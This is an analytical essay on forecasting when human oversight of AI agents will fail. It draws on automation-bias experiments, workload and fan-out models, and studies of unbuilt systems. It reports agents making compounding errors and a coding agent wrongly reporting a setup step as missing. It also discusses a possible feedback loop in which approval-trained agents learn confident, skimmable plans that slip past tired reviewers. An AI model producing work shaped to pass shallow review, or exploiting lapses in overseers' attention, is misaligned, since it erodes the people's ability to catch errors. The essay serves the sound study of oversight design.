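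Klein replies that some professionals do know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers, for instance, typically refuse to judge matters outside their field. He and Kahneman connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. An analyst could reasonably give more weight to what such people say about where they are unsure. It is less clear that overseers of AI agents belong in this group, because a developer may never get feedback on most of the changes she approves.

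### An approval nobody questioned

All of this concerns incidents that people can recall. Errors that nobody notices are a bigger problem for predicting oversight failures, because they never become incidents.

Suppose a developer at the online shop asks an agent to speed up the monthly sales report. The agent writes in its plan that the report will leave out cancelled orders, as it always has. But the new code also leaves out partly cancelled orders, such as one where the customer cancelled one item out of five and paid for the rest. The tests pass because the test data contain no partly cancelled orders. The developer reads the plan, thinks the code matches it, and approves the change after four minutes. Nobody investigates when reported sales drop by 1%, in a month when they might have dropped anyway.

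A year later, an analyst interviews this developer using the critical decision method and asks for a hard case in which experience made the difference. The developer describes some other job. The analyst asks about mistakes that were discovered later, but nobody has discovered this one. When asked where a newcomer would slip up, the developer might well say that tests don't always resemble real data, and would illustrate this with a job where that had caused trouble. The analyst's table would list reports as safe, routine work, if it listed them at all.

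More interviews would not necessarily fix this. Suppose agents at the company make 100 errors in a year, 50 glaring and 50 quiet, and overseers catch 45 of the glaring ones and 5 of the quiet ones. The overseers can talk about only the 50 errors they caught, 45 of which are glaring, while 45 of the 50 they missed are quiet. An analyst who took the interviews as a fair sample of errors would wrongly rank glaring errors as the greater danger.

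Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, argues that with many errors in electronic cockpits, nothing looks wrong, but one item on the displays doesn't fit with the others. Her best-known example is an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain short of Strasbourg airport. The crew apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and set "–33" on the control unit, but the unit was in a mode where those digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators learned of this error because the aeroplane crashed, whereas a sales report that is wrong by 1% has no such consequence to reveal the error. Mosier advises pilots to rely less on intuition and to check deliberately that all the indications are consistent. This is good advice in a cockpit, where the instruments are highly reliable, but it would not have helped the developer, because the plan, the code and the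 tests were consistent.

Naturalistic researchers do have a technique that works even if nobody has noticed a problem. In Klein's *premortem*, which both he and Kahneman recommend, a team describes its plan and then imagines that it was carried out and ended in disaster. Each member takes two minutes to write down the reasons. Treating the failure as certain is meant to help people think of more criticisms. Someone in the shop's accounts department might well come up with partly cancelled orders. But the exercise would also produce dozens of other possibilities, and it wouldn't show which of them a reviewer would miss. To find that out, somebody has to put the error in front of a reviewer and see whether they catch it.

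### Skitka's experiments

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, did this in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events on the map or the gauges. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events and gave instructions. These students knew that the gauges and the map were always right and that the aid was not.

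The aid did not report six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. Their errors were concentrated where it was wrong, which is where an overseer is needed. When asked afterwards, they estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of the events, but it had announced 94%, so in an interview they would have seemed properly sceptical of it, or even too sceptical.

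Trained pilots behaved similarly in simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The warning system announced an engine fire that didn't exist, and virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that there were five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. An analyst who interviewed them about engine fires would have written down the correct rule and predicted that they would follow it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that experts as well as novices check automation too little, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

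Skitka tested some remedies in a second experiment with 144 students. Half of the crews had a second person to help with the monitoring, some crews were told they must verify what the aid told them, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. None of these remedies reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about automation bias cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Adding a second reviewer at a weak point may therefore not catch more errors, although the second person in this experiment also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and a reviewer with no other task might help more.

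It is hard to know how far these rates apply to people who oversee AI agents. A developer has more at stake than the students did, but the students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, while checking a change to a program may take an hour. The direction of the effect seems much safer to generalise than its size.

The experiments also suggest that asking people about their attitudes may help predict who will fail. Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But Skitka's students filled in the questionnaire after the task, so their behaviour could have shaped their answers. *Bias in the Loop*, a recent experiment on AI with 2,784 participants, avoided this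 by surveying some of them about their attitudes a week before the task. The participants then saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and had to accept or flag the values that an AI had extracted from the tables.

### Experiments, rules, or no human judge

HB researchers therefore recommend measuring first. In a seeded-error trial, experimenters show overseers a known error and count how many catch it. In the shop's case, an experimenter could put the faulty sales report among nine sound changes and give the set to 30 developers. This would produce a detection rate, which no interview can supply, and it would account for the people who noticed nothing. Anthropic's test in which most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command was a trial of this kind. The main limitation of these trials is that experimenters can only plant errors they have thought of, so they may need interviews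 and premortems to decide what to plant.

They next recommend replacing judgement with fixed rules wherever possible. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, published 25 years after Meehl's review, presents evidence that a formula can predict better than clinical intuition even if it weights every factor equally. In oversight, a company could give each change one point if it deletes data, one if it touches more files than the plan said, and one if the reviewer is new to the programming language. Any change with two or more points would go to a second person. Such a rule is equally strict all day. But Kahneman and Klein list demanding conditions for a good formula, including a body of similar past cases, a reliable measure of success and little risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete. The last condition will be hard to meet because agents change every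 few months.

The most radical option is to take the decision away from people, as banks have largely done with loan applications. Kahneman and Klein think that algorithms have a clear advantage when cues are very weak, or when a task is so predictable that the main risk is inattention. Approving an agent's harmless commands may be a task of the second kind, and automated checks already do some of it. But Kahneman and Klein also agree that people must still supervise an algorithm that replaces a human judge, and they cite Skitka's experiments as evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant in that role. An organisation that automates its approvals would still need to run seeded-error trials on whoever supervises the automatic check.

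## The modellers' view: overload can be calculated from a description of the task

A seeded-error trial needs a working agent, people to oversee it and errors to plant, so an organisation can usually run one only after it has made most of its expensive choices. Performance modellers try to give a warning earlier. Like any task analyst, they start from a list of steps. They then estimate how long each step takes, how often it comes up, and how much it demands of a person's eyes, hands and mind, and add up these demands to find moments when the total exceeds what a person can handle. They hope to find failures that interviews with experts tend to miss because experts don't think of reading a tenth safe change as a difficult judgement.

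In *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability Evaluation using NGOMSL*, Kieras (1996) argues for calculating usability from a model of the design. User testing works, but it is slow and expensive, especially when the users are experts whose time is hard to get. Engineers in other fields make quantitative predictions from models. Kieras wanted software designers to do the same, and to keep user tests for questions they could not yet answer by calculation.

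### GOMS: how long the steps take

Kieras's guide teaches a version of GOMS, a method that Card, Moran and Newell introduced in 1983. The letters stand for the four parts of a description:

- A *goal* is what the person is trying to get done, such as answering an agent's permission request.
- *Operators* are small actions, such as a glance, a click or a simple decision.
- A *method* is a sequence of operators that achieves the goal.
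- *Selection rules* settle which method to use when there are several. A developer might approve a command on sight if it only reads files, but look in the folder first if it deletes something.

The analyst writes each method almost like a computer program, with one statement to a line. Kieras then estimates the time as

time = 0.1 s × number of statements + physical actions + mental operators + waiting for the system

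and allows 1.2 seconds for each mental operator if the analyst has no better figure.

Suppose the method for approving a command is to read it, decide whether it is safe, move the cursor to the button and click. Including an opening and a closing line, the method has six statements, which take 0.6 seconds in total. Reading and deciding are mental operators that take 1.2 seconds each, the mouse movement takes about 1.1 seconds and the click takes 0.2. The total is 4.3 seconds, which is probably about right for someone who approves commands all day. But the time for judging whether the command is safe would be 1.2 seconds both for a command that lists the files in a folder and for one that deletes a customer database.

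Kieras acknowledges this limit. He treats reading as a "black box", because a designer usually needs to know how much a user has to read, not how reading works. His example of a description too coarse to use is a programming method whose steps include "invent algorithm" and "debug program". These steps take unknown and very different amounts of time, so adding them up is pointless. "Decide whether this plan fits our customers" is the same kind of step. GOMS can therefore predict how quickly a developer could approve a plan, but the time it takes to judge one has to be found another way.

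He also gives some advice on mental workload, which he calls "rather speculative". One suggestion is to count the items a person must hold in mind at once and expect trouble above five. A developer reviewing a second round of fixes might already be holding five: the rule from the plan, the names of two functions, the test that failed and the reason for the first fix.

Kieras's version assumes that people do one thing at a time, but skilled people overlap their actions. A later version of the method, CPM-GOMS, allows for this. John, Vera and colleagues describe it in *Automating CPM-GOMS*. The analyst breaks each action into perceptual, cognitive and motor steps that last fractions of a second, and draws a line between two steps when one needs the other's result. Two steps can overlap unless a line joins them or both need the same resource, such as the right hand. The longest chain of steps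 that must each wait for the one before, called the critical path, sets the time for the whole task.

In their example, a person carefully moves the cursor to a target and clicks. Moving the cursor takes 182 milliseconds but adds nothing to the total, because the hand moves while the eyes are still finding the target. The total is a little under a second, which is the time needed to look, recognise the target, check that the cursor has arrived and press the button. John and colleagues recommend the method for skilled people doing routine tasks, and mention that one such analysis saved a telephone company $2 million a year.

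The same reasoning applies to tasks that take minutes. Suppose an agent takes 10 minutes to write a change, then the tests run for 5 minutes while the developer spends 25 minutes reading it. The job takes 35 minutes, and faster tests wouldn't shorten it, because the developer is still reading when they finish. As agents get faster, the person's reading takes up a growing share of the longest chain of steps, so anyone who wants the job done sooner has a reason to shorten the reading.

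### Scoring workload by channel

A timeline shows whether a person has enough time for their tasks, but not whether they can do two of them at once. In the 1980s the US Army wanted to know whether the LHX, a light helicopter it was planning, would need one pilot or two. In *Predicting Operator Workload During System Design*, Aldrich and Szabo describe a scoring method that a contractor developed to answer this question.

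Analysts divide a mission into segments, the segments into functions and the functions into tasks. For each task, they write a short description of what it demands of the pilot's vision, hearing, thinking, hand movements and bodily sense of position. They compare each description with a standard scale and give it a rating from 1 to 7. At least two analysts do this separately and then agree on a figure. They get the length of each task from experienced people, or sometimes from a stopwatch. A computer then goes through the mission in steps of half a second and, in each channel, adds up the ratings of all the tasks under way at that moment:

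load in a channel = sum of the ratings of all current tasks in that channel

A total of 8 counts as an overload. The Army used such forecasts in weighing one pilot against two before anyone had validated them.

The scoring might look like this for someone who oversees coding agents. The ratings are invented, and a zero means the task doesn't use the channel.

| Activity | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
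|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a change | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Watching another agent's log | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Answering a colleague's question | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Reading a change while watching a log gives a visual load of 9, which is an overload, and a cognitive load of 7, which is not. Reading a change while answering a colleague gives a visual load of 5 and a cognitive load of 11, so the overload is cognitive. An analyst could suggest a different remedy for each. If the second agent made a sound when something went wrong, the developer could stop watching its log, but a sound would not help her think about two things at once. An interview would probably not separate the two cases as clearly, because she might describe both as being too busy.

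The highest rating is 7 and overload starts at 8, so a single task can never count as overload. A developer reading a subtle change to unfamiliar code, with nothing else competing for their attention, scores 7 at most. The method would show no problem there, but an expert interviewed about hard judgements might well name it as the most dangerous moment of the day.

The analyst also has to decide what conditions to assume. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Task Analysis of the UH-60 Mission and Decision Rules* (1989) applied the method to an existing transport helicopter and its 138 tasks, and deliberately assumed the best case, with good weather, no emergencies and a full moon on night flights. If the crew is overloaded even then, it needs help in any conditions. But a crew that copes under a full moon may not cope in fog. Likewise, overseers who cope in a model where every agent behaves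 well may not cope when agents misbehave.

### Three kinds of load

*Cognitive task load analysis* (Neerincx, 2003) uses only three factors to describe the load on people who run a ship's engines, power and damage control. *Time occupied* is the share of the available time spent working, and a common rule of thumb is to keep it below 70 to 80%. The *level of information processing* depends on whether the person acts automatically, follows a known rule or has to work out something new, and Neerincx measures it by the share of actions that require working out something new. *Task-set switches* occur when the person has to drop one problem and take up another with its own goal and facts. Different combinations of these factors lead to different problems, and the last column applies them to overseers of AI agents.

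| Problem | Time occupied | Level of processing | Switches | An overseer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Low | Low | Low | Waiting all afternoon for an agent that rarely asks anything |
| Loss of vigilance | High | Low | Low | Watching a log for one bad command |
| Cognitive lock-up | High | Any | High | Finishing one review while a more urgent request waits |
| Overload | High | High | High | Judging unfamiliar changes from several agents in turn |

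Unlike overload, which can occur at any moment, underload appears only after a while. Vigilance can begin to decline after about ten minutes of watching without acting. A modeller can therefore predict some of the failures caused by having too little to do, provided the task description includes the quiet periods.

Neerincx shows how to do the analysis for a system that doesn't exist yet. The Royal Netherlands Navy was developing a control system for a new frigate. The analysts imagined about 40 scenarios and worked out two very different ones in detail: a fire in the galley while the ship was in harbour with a small crew, and severe damage in wartime. Navy experts estimated the fastest and slowest time for each action and said what level of thinking it required. The analysts used these judgements to draw up a timeline for every member of the future crew.

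People were busy for between 8% and 70% of the time, so the design looked safe judged by time alone. But in the wartime scenario, one manager had to switch problems 54 times an hour, or about every 67 seconds. One operator had a new problem every 20 seconds for five minutes, and nearly all of them required working something out. Neerincx expected that the operator would not manage and that the whole crew would suffer, because others were waiting for his results. This prediction is unusually precise about where and under what conditions oversight would fail. It still came too late to have much influence, because the Navy had already started building the control system.

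Someone who supervises several coding agents is probably more like this operator than a pilot. Each agent's question has its own goal, files and history, so answering 15 short questions in an hour may be harder than doing one long review in the same time, even if both take 40 minutes of work.

### Fan-out: how many agents one person can keep running

Fan-out is the estimated number of agents or robots that one person can keep running. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built it from two quantities. One is the time a robot can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, here *N* minutes. The other is the attention it then needs from a person, *I* minutes. The robot takes up a share *I* / (*N* + *I*) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

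fan-out = (*N* + *I*) / *I*

For an agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, this is (20 + 4) / 4 = 6. Each agent's cycle lasts 24 minutes, which is long enough for six 4-minute periods of attention.

Fan-out rises to 11 if the agent runs for 40 minutes instead of 20, or if the overseer spends 2 minutes on each request instead of 4. A company that looks only at fan-out can't tell whether its agents have improved or its overseers have started to skim.

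Olsen and Goodrich warn that the equation leaves things out. Each robot takes more effort to deal with as the number of robots grows, because the person has more to remember. Designers can also raise *N* without improving anything, for instance by making a robot so slow that it takes longer to get into trouble. And *I* is hard to measure, since most of the effort is mental and an observer can't tell whether somebody is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people kept active and used the equation to calculate the interaction effort. The resulting figures are useful for comparing two designs, but they can't be used to test the equation because they were calculated from it.

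Agents that do different jobs need a separate check. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) check whether each robot in a mixed team can run unattended for long enough while the person deals with the others. For example, one agent might work for an hour and then need a 15-minute review, while another runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. Together they take up only about 37% of the overseer's time, but the team fails the check because the second agent can stop and wait for several minutes during the long review. Crandall and colleagues also point out that a person who returns to a robot needs time to catch up, and the robot's performance may keep falling during that time.

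### What happens when requests arrive at random

A fan-out of 6 holds only if the six agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two agents will sometimes stop at the same moment, and at other times none will need anything. Factories had the same problem when one repairer looked after several machines, and the standard model of that problem also fits the overseer.

In this model, each agent runs for an average of 20 minutes and each request takes an average of 4 minutes to review. Both times follow an exponential distribution, so short times are common, long ones are rare, and the time already elapsed does not help predict when a run or review will end.

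Take three agents. Let *p*₀ be the share of time in which no agent needs the overseer, *p*₁ the share in which one does, and so on up to *p*₃. A running agent stops at a rate of 1/20 per minute, and a busy overseer finishes at a rate of 1/4 per minute. In the long run, the number of agents in need must go up from none to one as often as it comes back down from one to none, and the same holds for each later step. That gives three equations:

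- *p*₀ × 3/20 = *p*₁ × 1/4, so *p*₁ = 0.6 *p*₀
- *p*₁ × 2/20 = *p*₂ × 1/4, so *p*₂ = 0.4 *p*₁ = 0.24 *p*₀
- *p*₂ × 1/20 = *p*₃ × 1/4, so *p*₃ = 0.2 *p*₂ = 0.048 *p*₀

The four shares add up to 1.888 *p*₀, which must equal 1, so *p*₀ is 0.53 and the overseer is busy for the other 47% of the time. An overseer who is busy 47% of the time and needs 4 minutes per request finishes one every 8.5 minutes, so each of the three agents gets an answer every 25.5 minutes. The agent spends 20 of those minutes running and 4 with the overseer, which leaves an average wait of 1.5 minutes.

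The same steps for larger numbers of agents give this:

| Agents | Overseer busy | Average wait per request | Share of an agent's time spent running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 78% |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 67% |
| 10 | 98% | 16.7 minutes | 49% |

With six agents, a request waits longer than it takes to answer. The overseer is already at or above the usual limit of 70 to 80% busy, but is still idle almost a fifth of the time, when no agent needs anything. To stay below 70%, this overseer could take on only four agents (60% busy), since a fifth agent would raise that to 72%.

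The calculated waits would be shorter if requests all took about the same time, and longer if the agents tended to stop together, for example because they all rely on a test system that has broken down. The calculation also assumes that the overseer notices at once when an agent needs help.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that last assumption. They added the waiting time *W* to the formula, counting both the time an aircraft spends in the queue and the time before the operator realises that it needs attention:

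fan-out = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

If the overseer in the example took 4 minutes on average to notice that an agent had stopped, fan-out would fall from 6 to 3.5 even without a queue.

To see how much this matters, they had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. When a drone needed attention, it waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed, and 35 seconds in the queue. In the busier sessions, including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The people who struggled most had software that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in adjusting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three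 people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the result suggests that a queueing calculation covers the smaller part of the problem.

### When an agent should ask, and when a person should step in

Recent work on AI agents treats the overseer's attention as something to ration. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider several agents that share one overseer and each lack a fact they need. For instance, an agent writing a daily sales report doesn't know which time zone defines a business day, and another building a checkout doesn't know whether a customer may combine two discounts. An agent can search old records for the answer, ask the overseer, or work on parts of the job that don't depend on it.

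Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. After one failure, the next search has a 21% chance, and after two, 14%. At some point, asking the person becomes better than searching again. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, since the person can answer while it keeps working, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Wang and colleagues also prove that no policy that considers each task separately is optimal, because the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting.

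They propose a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the rule's total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions was within 0.07% of the optimum on average, and 18 to 31% lower than under three common rules for when to ask. In terms of fan-out, a rule like this reduces the number of requests, or moves them to better moments, without requiring the overseer to read faster.

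In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study one agent over time. They start from the idea that errors cluster, because an agent that has misread something goes on to use the misreading. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to open a script in the wrong location, although it had already found the right location. Later it looked at code that contained a setup step, then reported that the step was missing.

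They represent this with a rate of errors that jumps after each error and then fades:

current error rate = baseline + a contribution from each past error that shrinks with time

Suppose the baseline is one error an hour, and each error raises the rate by two an hour, an increase that halves every ten minutes. Just after a first error the rate is three an hour, and twenty minutes later it is still one and a half. On two sets of recorded agent runs, models in which each error temporarily raises the error rate predicted errors better than models without this effect. The analyses were exploratory, and one set contained only 52 errors to predict, so the evidence that errors cluster is stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

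Yan and colleagues then ask when a person should take over, how much effort to spend on checking and when to hand control back, given that checking and switching both carry a penalty. In simulations, a policy that learned from recent errors did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. This implies that a company shouldn't treat the 4 minutes of attention per request as a constant. An overseer who has just caught a mistake has good reason to spend longer on the next few requests from the same agent.

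### The overseer who answers without reading

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The main objection to the modellers' whole approach is that the fan-out formula contains no error rate. The modellers count how long a person takes, which can be short because the person skips the reading.

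If the overseer approves every request after 5 seconds, fan-out rises from 6 to 241. The queue disappears, and her workload stays far below the usual warning limits. By every measure, she has the lightest workload of any overseer in the company, but she may not be catching any problems. This case is plausible, since users of Anthropic's coding agent approve nearly all of its permission requests.

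Overload can also go unnoticed when an overseer copes by skimming. Suppose a company gives one overseer ten agents. She is busy 98% of the time and requests wait an average of 16.7 minutes, so she starts to skim, spending 2 minutes on each request instead of 4. The average wait falls to 3.5 minutes, and she handles about 24 requests an hour instead of 15. A manager who measures *I* from the logs would get 2 minutes, calculate a fan-out of 11, and conclude that she has room for one more agent.

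The 2026 papers have the same gap. Wang and colleagues assume that the person's answers are correct, to study timing separately from reliability. Yan and colleagues assume that the person sees each error promptly, and acknowledge that errors could build up if detection were slow. Both assumptions are reasonable ways to simplify the mathematics, but they leave out the overseer's failures, so the results show how to make the best use of good oversight but not where oversight will fail.

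One of the modellers' answers is that they never claimed so much. Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula to set an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not to predict the actual number, and Crandall (2009) called the two times used to calculate fan-out valuable but "not rich enough". An upper limit can still show that a plan won't work. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the schedule allows 5, no reviewer can do it properly, however skilled or conscientious. This seems right, and it is very useful because an analyst can make that comparison before deployment.

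Modellers can also reply that the objection misuses the definition. Olsen and Goodrich's interaction is supposed to restore the robot to acceptable performance, so five seconds and a click don't count as an interaction if the agent carries on with a bad plan. The analyst should enter the time an adequate review needs, not the time people happen to take. But it is hard to know what is adequate. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that is quickly getting closer to its target while heading into a dead end, and someone watching its speed would think it was doing well. To find out how long an adequate review of an agent's code takes, an experimenter would have to plant errors and measure how detection changes with reading time, which is the experiment heuristics-and-biases researchers already wanted.

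With such a figure, though, the calculation becomes more useful than either method alone. If reviewers in a trial need about 4 minutes to catch most planted errors, and logged approvals of similar changes take 30 seconds, the company has evidence of a breakdown without waiting for an accident. If the timeline for a planned system leaves only 30 seconds for review, the company can predict the breakdown before building the system.

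Modellers have kept adding the failures that critics said were missing. Neerincx added switching and the level of thinking to time occupied, and Cummings and Mitchell extended fan-out to include the failure to notice. But they count that failure as a delay, the time before the operator attends to a vehicle, and a wrong decision made promptly adds nothing to it. Skitka's students could check their automated aid by glancing at another part of the screen, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A glance takes almost no time, so a modeller who counted only the time needed to check would have predicted that they would be fine.

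## The doubters' view: a new system changes the work, so there is nothing yet to analyse

A modeller needs a list of steps from someone who knows them. When Neerincx's analysts forecast the workload on an unfinished frigate, they could ask navy experts how long each action would take, because earlier ships also had fires and broken engines. A company about to deploy its first AI agent may have nobody to ask. Nehme, Scott, Cummings and Furusho pointed out in 2006, in *Generating requirements for futuristic hetrogenous unmanned systems*, that CTA generally relies on experts, documents and earlier versions of the system, none of which exist for a new kind of system.

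The company could study people who do similar work, but doubters argue that the new system will change the work, so even a perfect description of today's practice would describe the wrong job. Woods and Dekker (2000), in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*, called this the envisioned world problem. New technology can change how people reach their goals, what counts as expertise, and how things go wrong.

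*Envisioning User Requirements for First-of-a-Kind Future Rotorcraft* (Sushereba, Militello and colleagues) gives an example from US Army helicopters that flew medical evacuations in Afghanistan. Dust from desert landings hid the ground from pilots, so the Army added an infrared sensor that could detect it. Interviews with pilots about their worst landings would have supported this decision. But the sensor sat low on the landing gear, where a landing could damage it, and it was so expensive that any damage counted as the most serious class of accident. The Army also never approved it as an instrument for landing in dust, and many pilots preferred to fly without it. These difficulties arose only after the sensor was added, so pilots interviewed beforehand could not have described them.

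Woods and Dekker also gave four reasons to distrust anyone's description of a future system. There are usually several competing versions of the system, and each would change the work differently. Every description leaves out most of the detail. The system's promoters easily lose touch with the relevant research. They also become too confident that the system will have only the effects they predict.

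Researchers may be no better than promoters at getting from present work to future work. In *How can ergonomics influence design?* (2004), Dekker and Nyce examined experiments, surveys and close observations of air traffic controllers who used paper flight strips to keep track of aircraft. All three kinds of research relied on rhetoric and argument as well as method to make findings about present work seem relevant to future work, and the field has rarely examined whether such arguments are sound. The interview about the database clean-up script is open to the same criticism, because it provides a lot of information about one afternoon with one agent but only an argument for applying that information to next year's agent.

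### Why a forecast about an agent may not last

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons why AI agents make this harder. Developers build agents to work in many settings without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, or all the ways it might fail. Testing long sequences thoroughly also costs more than most companies can afford. These limits matter for CTA because an analyst can describe the judgement needed to catch an error only after imagining the error, at least in outline.

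Their other reason is that overseeing agents wears down the overseer. Besides the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, they suggest a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to evaluate or train a system. A tired overseer accepts a vague plan because it reads smoothly, when an alert one would have rejected it. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and the next review will be shallower still. Mitchell and colleagues offer this as a risk and have not measured it.

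They don't discuss forecasts made before launch, but it follows from their argument that such forecasts go out of date. Suppose an analyst tests a group of overseers in March who have just stopped doing the work themselves. By September they are out of practice, and the developer has probably replaced the agent with a newer version. Even if the March result was correct, it may be a poor guide to how the overseers perform in September.

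Organisations change the work too. *Concept Development for Future Domains* (Shadrick, Lussier and Hinkle, 2005) quotes a review of the Gulf War by Cordesman and Wagner, who found that designers had meant much of the equipment to reduce fatigue and simplify soldiers' tasks. Commanders took advantage of this to ask for more flights, faster manoeuvres and firing at longer ranges. An analyst's correct estimate of a crew's spare time would have become wrong once commanders filled that time with more work. Similarly, a manager who learns that an overseer is busy only 60% of the time may well assign her another agent.

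### Rehearsing a job that nobody has

Woods and Dekker did not conclude that prediction was hopeless. They had tried it themselves a year earlier in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which studied free flight, a proposed system that did not exist anywhere at the time. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong, an arrangement known as management by exception.

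They invited four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot to a laboratory and taught them the future rules from mocked-up handbook pages. Then they showed the group a drawing of a future radar screen and described an incident. Two streams of traffic are crossing. One aircraft reports that it is starting to climb, then loses its radio, and its altitude readings stop too. The group had to deal with this under the new rules, talking aloud, with no time limit.

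One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft, and another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every pilot to announce each turn and climb, but there would have been too many messages to handle. If they took control of only the aircraft in front, they might steer those into the ones behind. A general warning would be little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the pilots could probably see the silent aircraft better than the controllers could.

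Dekker and Woods predicted from this that controllers would be in a double bind. If they step in early, they have little evidence that it is necessary and have to disrupt many aircraft, but if they wait for the evidence, they may have no time left to use it. Dekker and Woods argued that training might help a little but could not remove the dilemma. An automatic alarm could not remove it either, because somebody has to decide when it goes off, and that is usually too early or too late. Anthropic's coding agent, which goes back to asking the person after three blocked commands in a row or twenty in a session, has the same problem. Three blocks might only mean that the automated check is cautious, while an agent with nineteen scattered blocks might have been on the wrong track for hours.

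This small study couldn't show whether controllers would eventually have found a habit that worked. But the participants could not agree even without time pressure, which is fairly good evidence that the job as designed was unclear. Dekker and Woods also argued against waiting until the system is finished, because by then it is much harder to change. They argued that the validity of a study of future work depends more on realistic problems and participants with real expertise than on a realistic simulator.

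### Hybrid cognitive task analysis

Hybrid cognitive task analysis, which Nehme and colleagues introduced in the 2006 paper, is a more systematic way to handle the lack of experts. The analyst starts with a scenario and a list of goals, then works out what a person would have to decide and know.

Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues used hybrid cognitive task analysis to design screens for one person supervising three drones (*Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*). A cargo drone has to land somewhere dangerous to deliver or pick up supplies or people, and two scout drones look for a safe route and landing site. The analysis has four steps.

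1. The *scenario task overview* divides the mission into phases and tasks. Here there were five phases (assignment, take-off, en route, landing to load or unload, and return) and 28 tasks. The analysts marked each task as something done once in sequence or continuously.
2. The *event flow diagram* is a flowchart of each phase. This one had 91 blocks, among them 39 processes, 20 decisions and 14 loops. Three monitoring loops ran through the whole mission and could interrupt anything else, for instance when a drone was low on fuel.
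3. A *decision ladder* takes one difficult decision apart. It shows each mental activity in a box and what the person knows as a result in an oval.
4. The *situation awareness requirements* list what the person must perceive, understand and foresee. There were 50. On the way to the landing site, for example, the operator must see enemy vehicles, weather and obstacles, understand that the route is no longer safe, and foresee what this does to the schedule.

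The original version put the fourth step before the third, and in either order the designer uses both lists.

The ladder for choosing a route begins when the scouts find possible routes or the current one becomes dangerous. The operator then decides in one of two ways. They can pick a likely route, check its safety and fuel use, and accept it if it is good enough, much as Klein's fire officers did with their options. Or they can rank their criteria, compare all the routes and take the best. Beside the activities, Macbeth and colleagues noted how much a computer could do: nothing, recommend an answer, or act unless the operator objects within a set time.

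They also introduced a symbol for activities in which the operator has to balance many variables under time pressure and will probably need a computer's help. This is the closest their analysis comes to predicting a breakdown. But the operator would then also have to judge whether the computer's ranking of routes is sensible, and that judgement needs a decision ladder too.

The analysis was meant to guide the design of a display, so it ends with a list of what the operator needs, which the designers turned into screens. One result was a map that shows a route in blue if it is safe, red if it is unsafe and yellow if the computer can't tell. To predict failures instead, an analyst would check the same list against the planned screen and schedule.

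### An invented example: refunds

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent will read each customer's message, look up the order, and pay or refuse the refund. Requests for more than $200 will go to an overseer, along with the agent's recommendation. The shop expects 60 of these a day and has set aside three hours for them, or three minutes each.

The scenario overview might have four phases: a request arrives, the agent investigates, someone decides, and the money goes out. The event flow diagram shows that most requests never reach the overseer. It also shows a loop that runs all day, in which she watches the total paid out and stops her other work if it rises suddenly.

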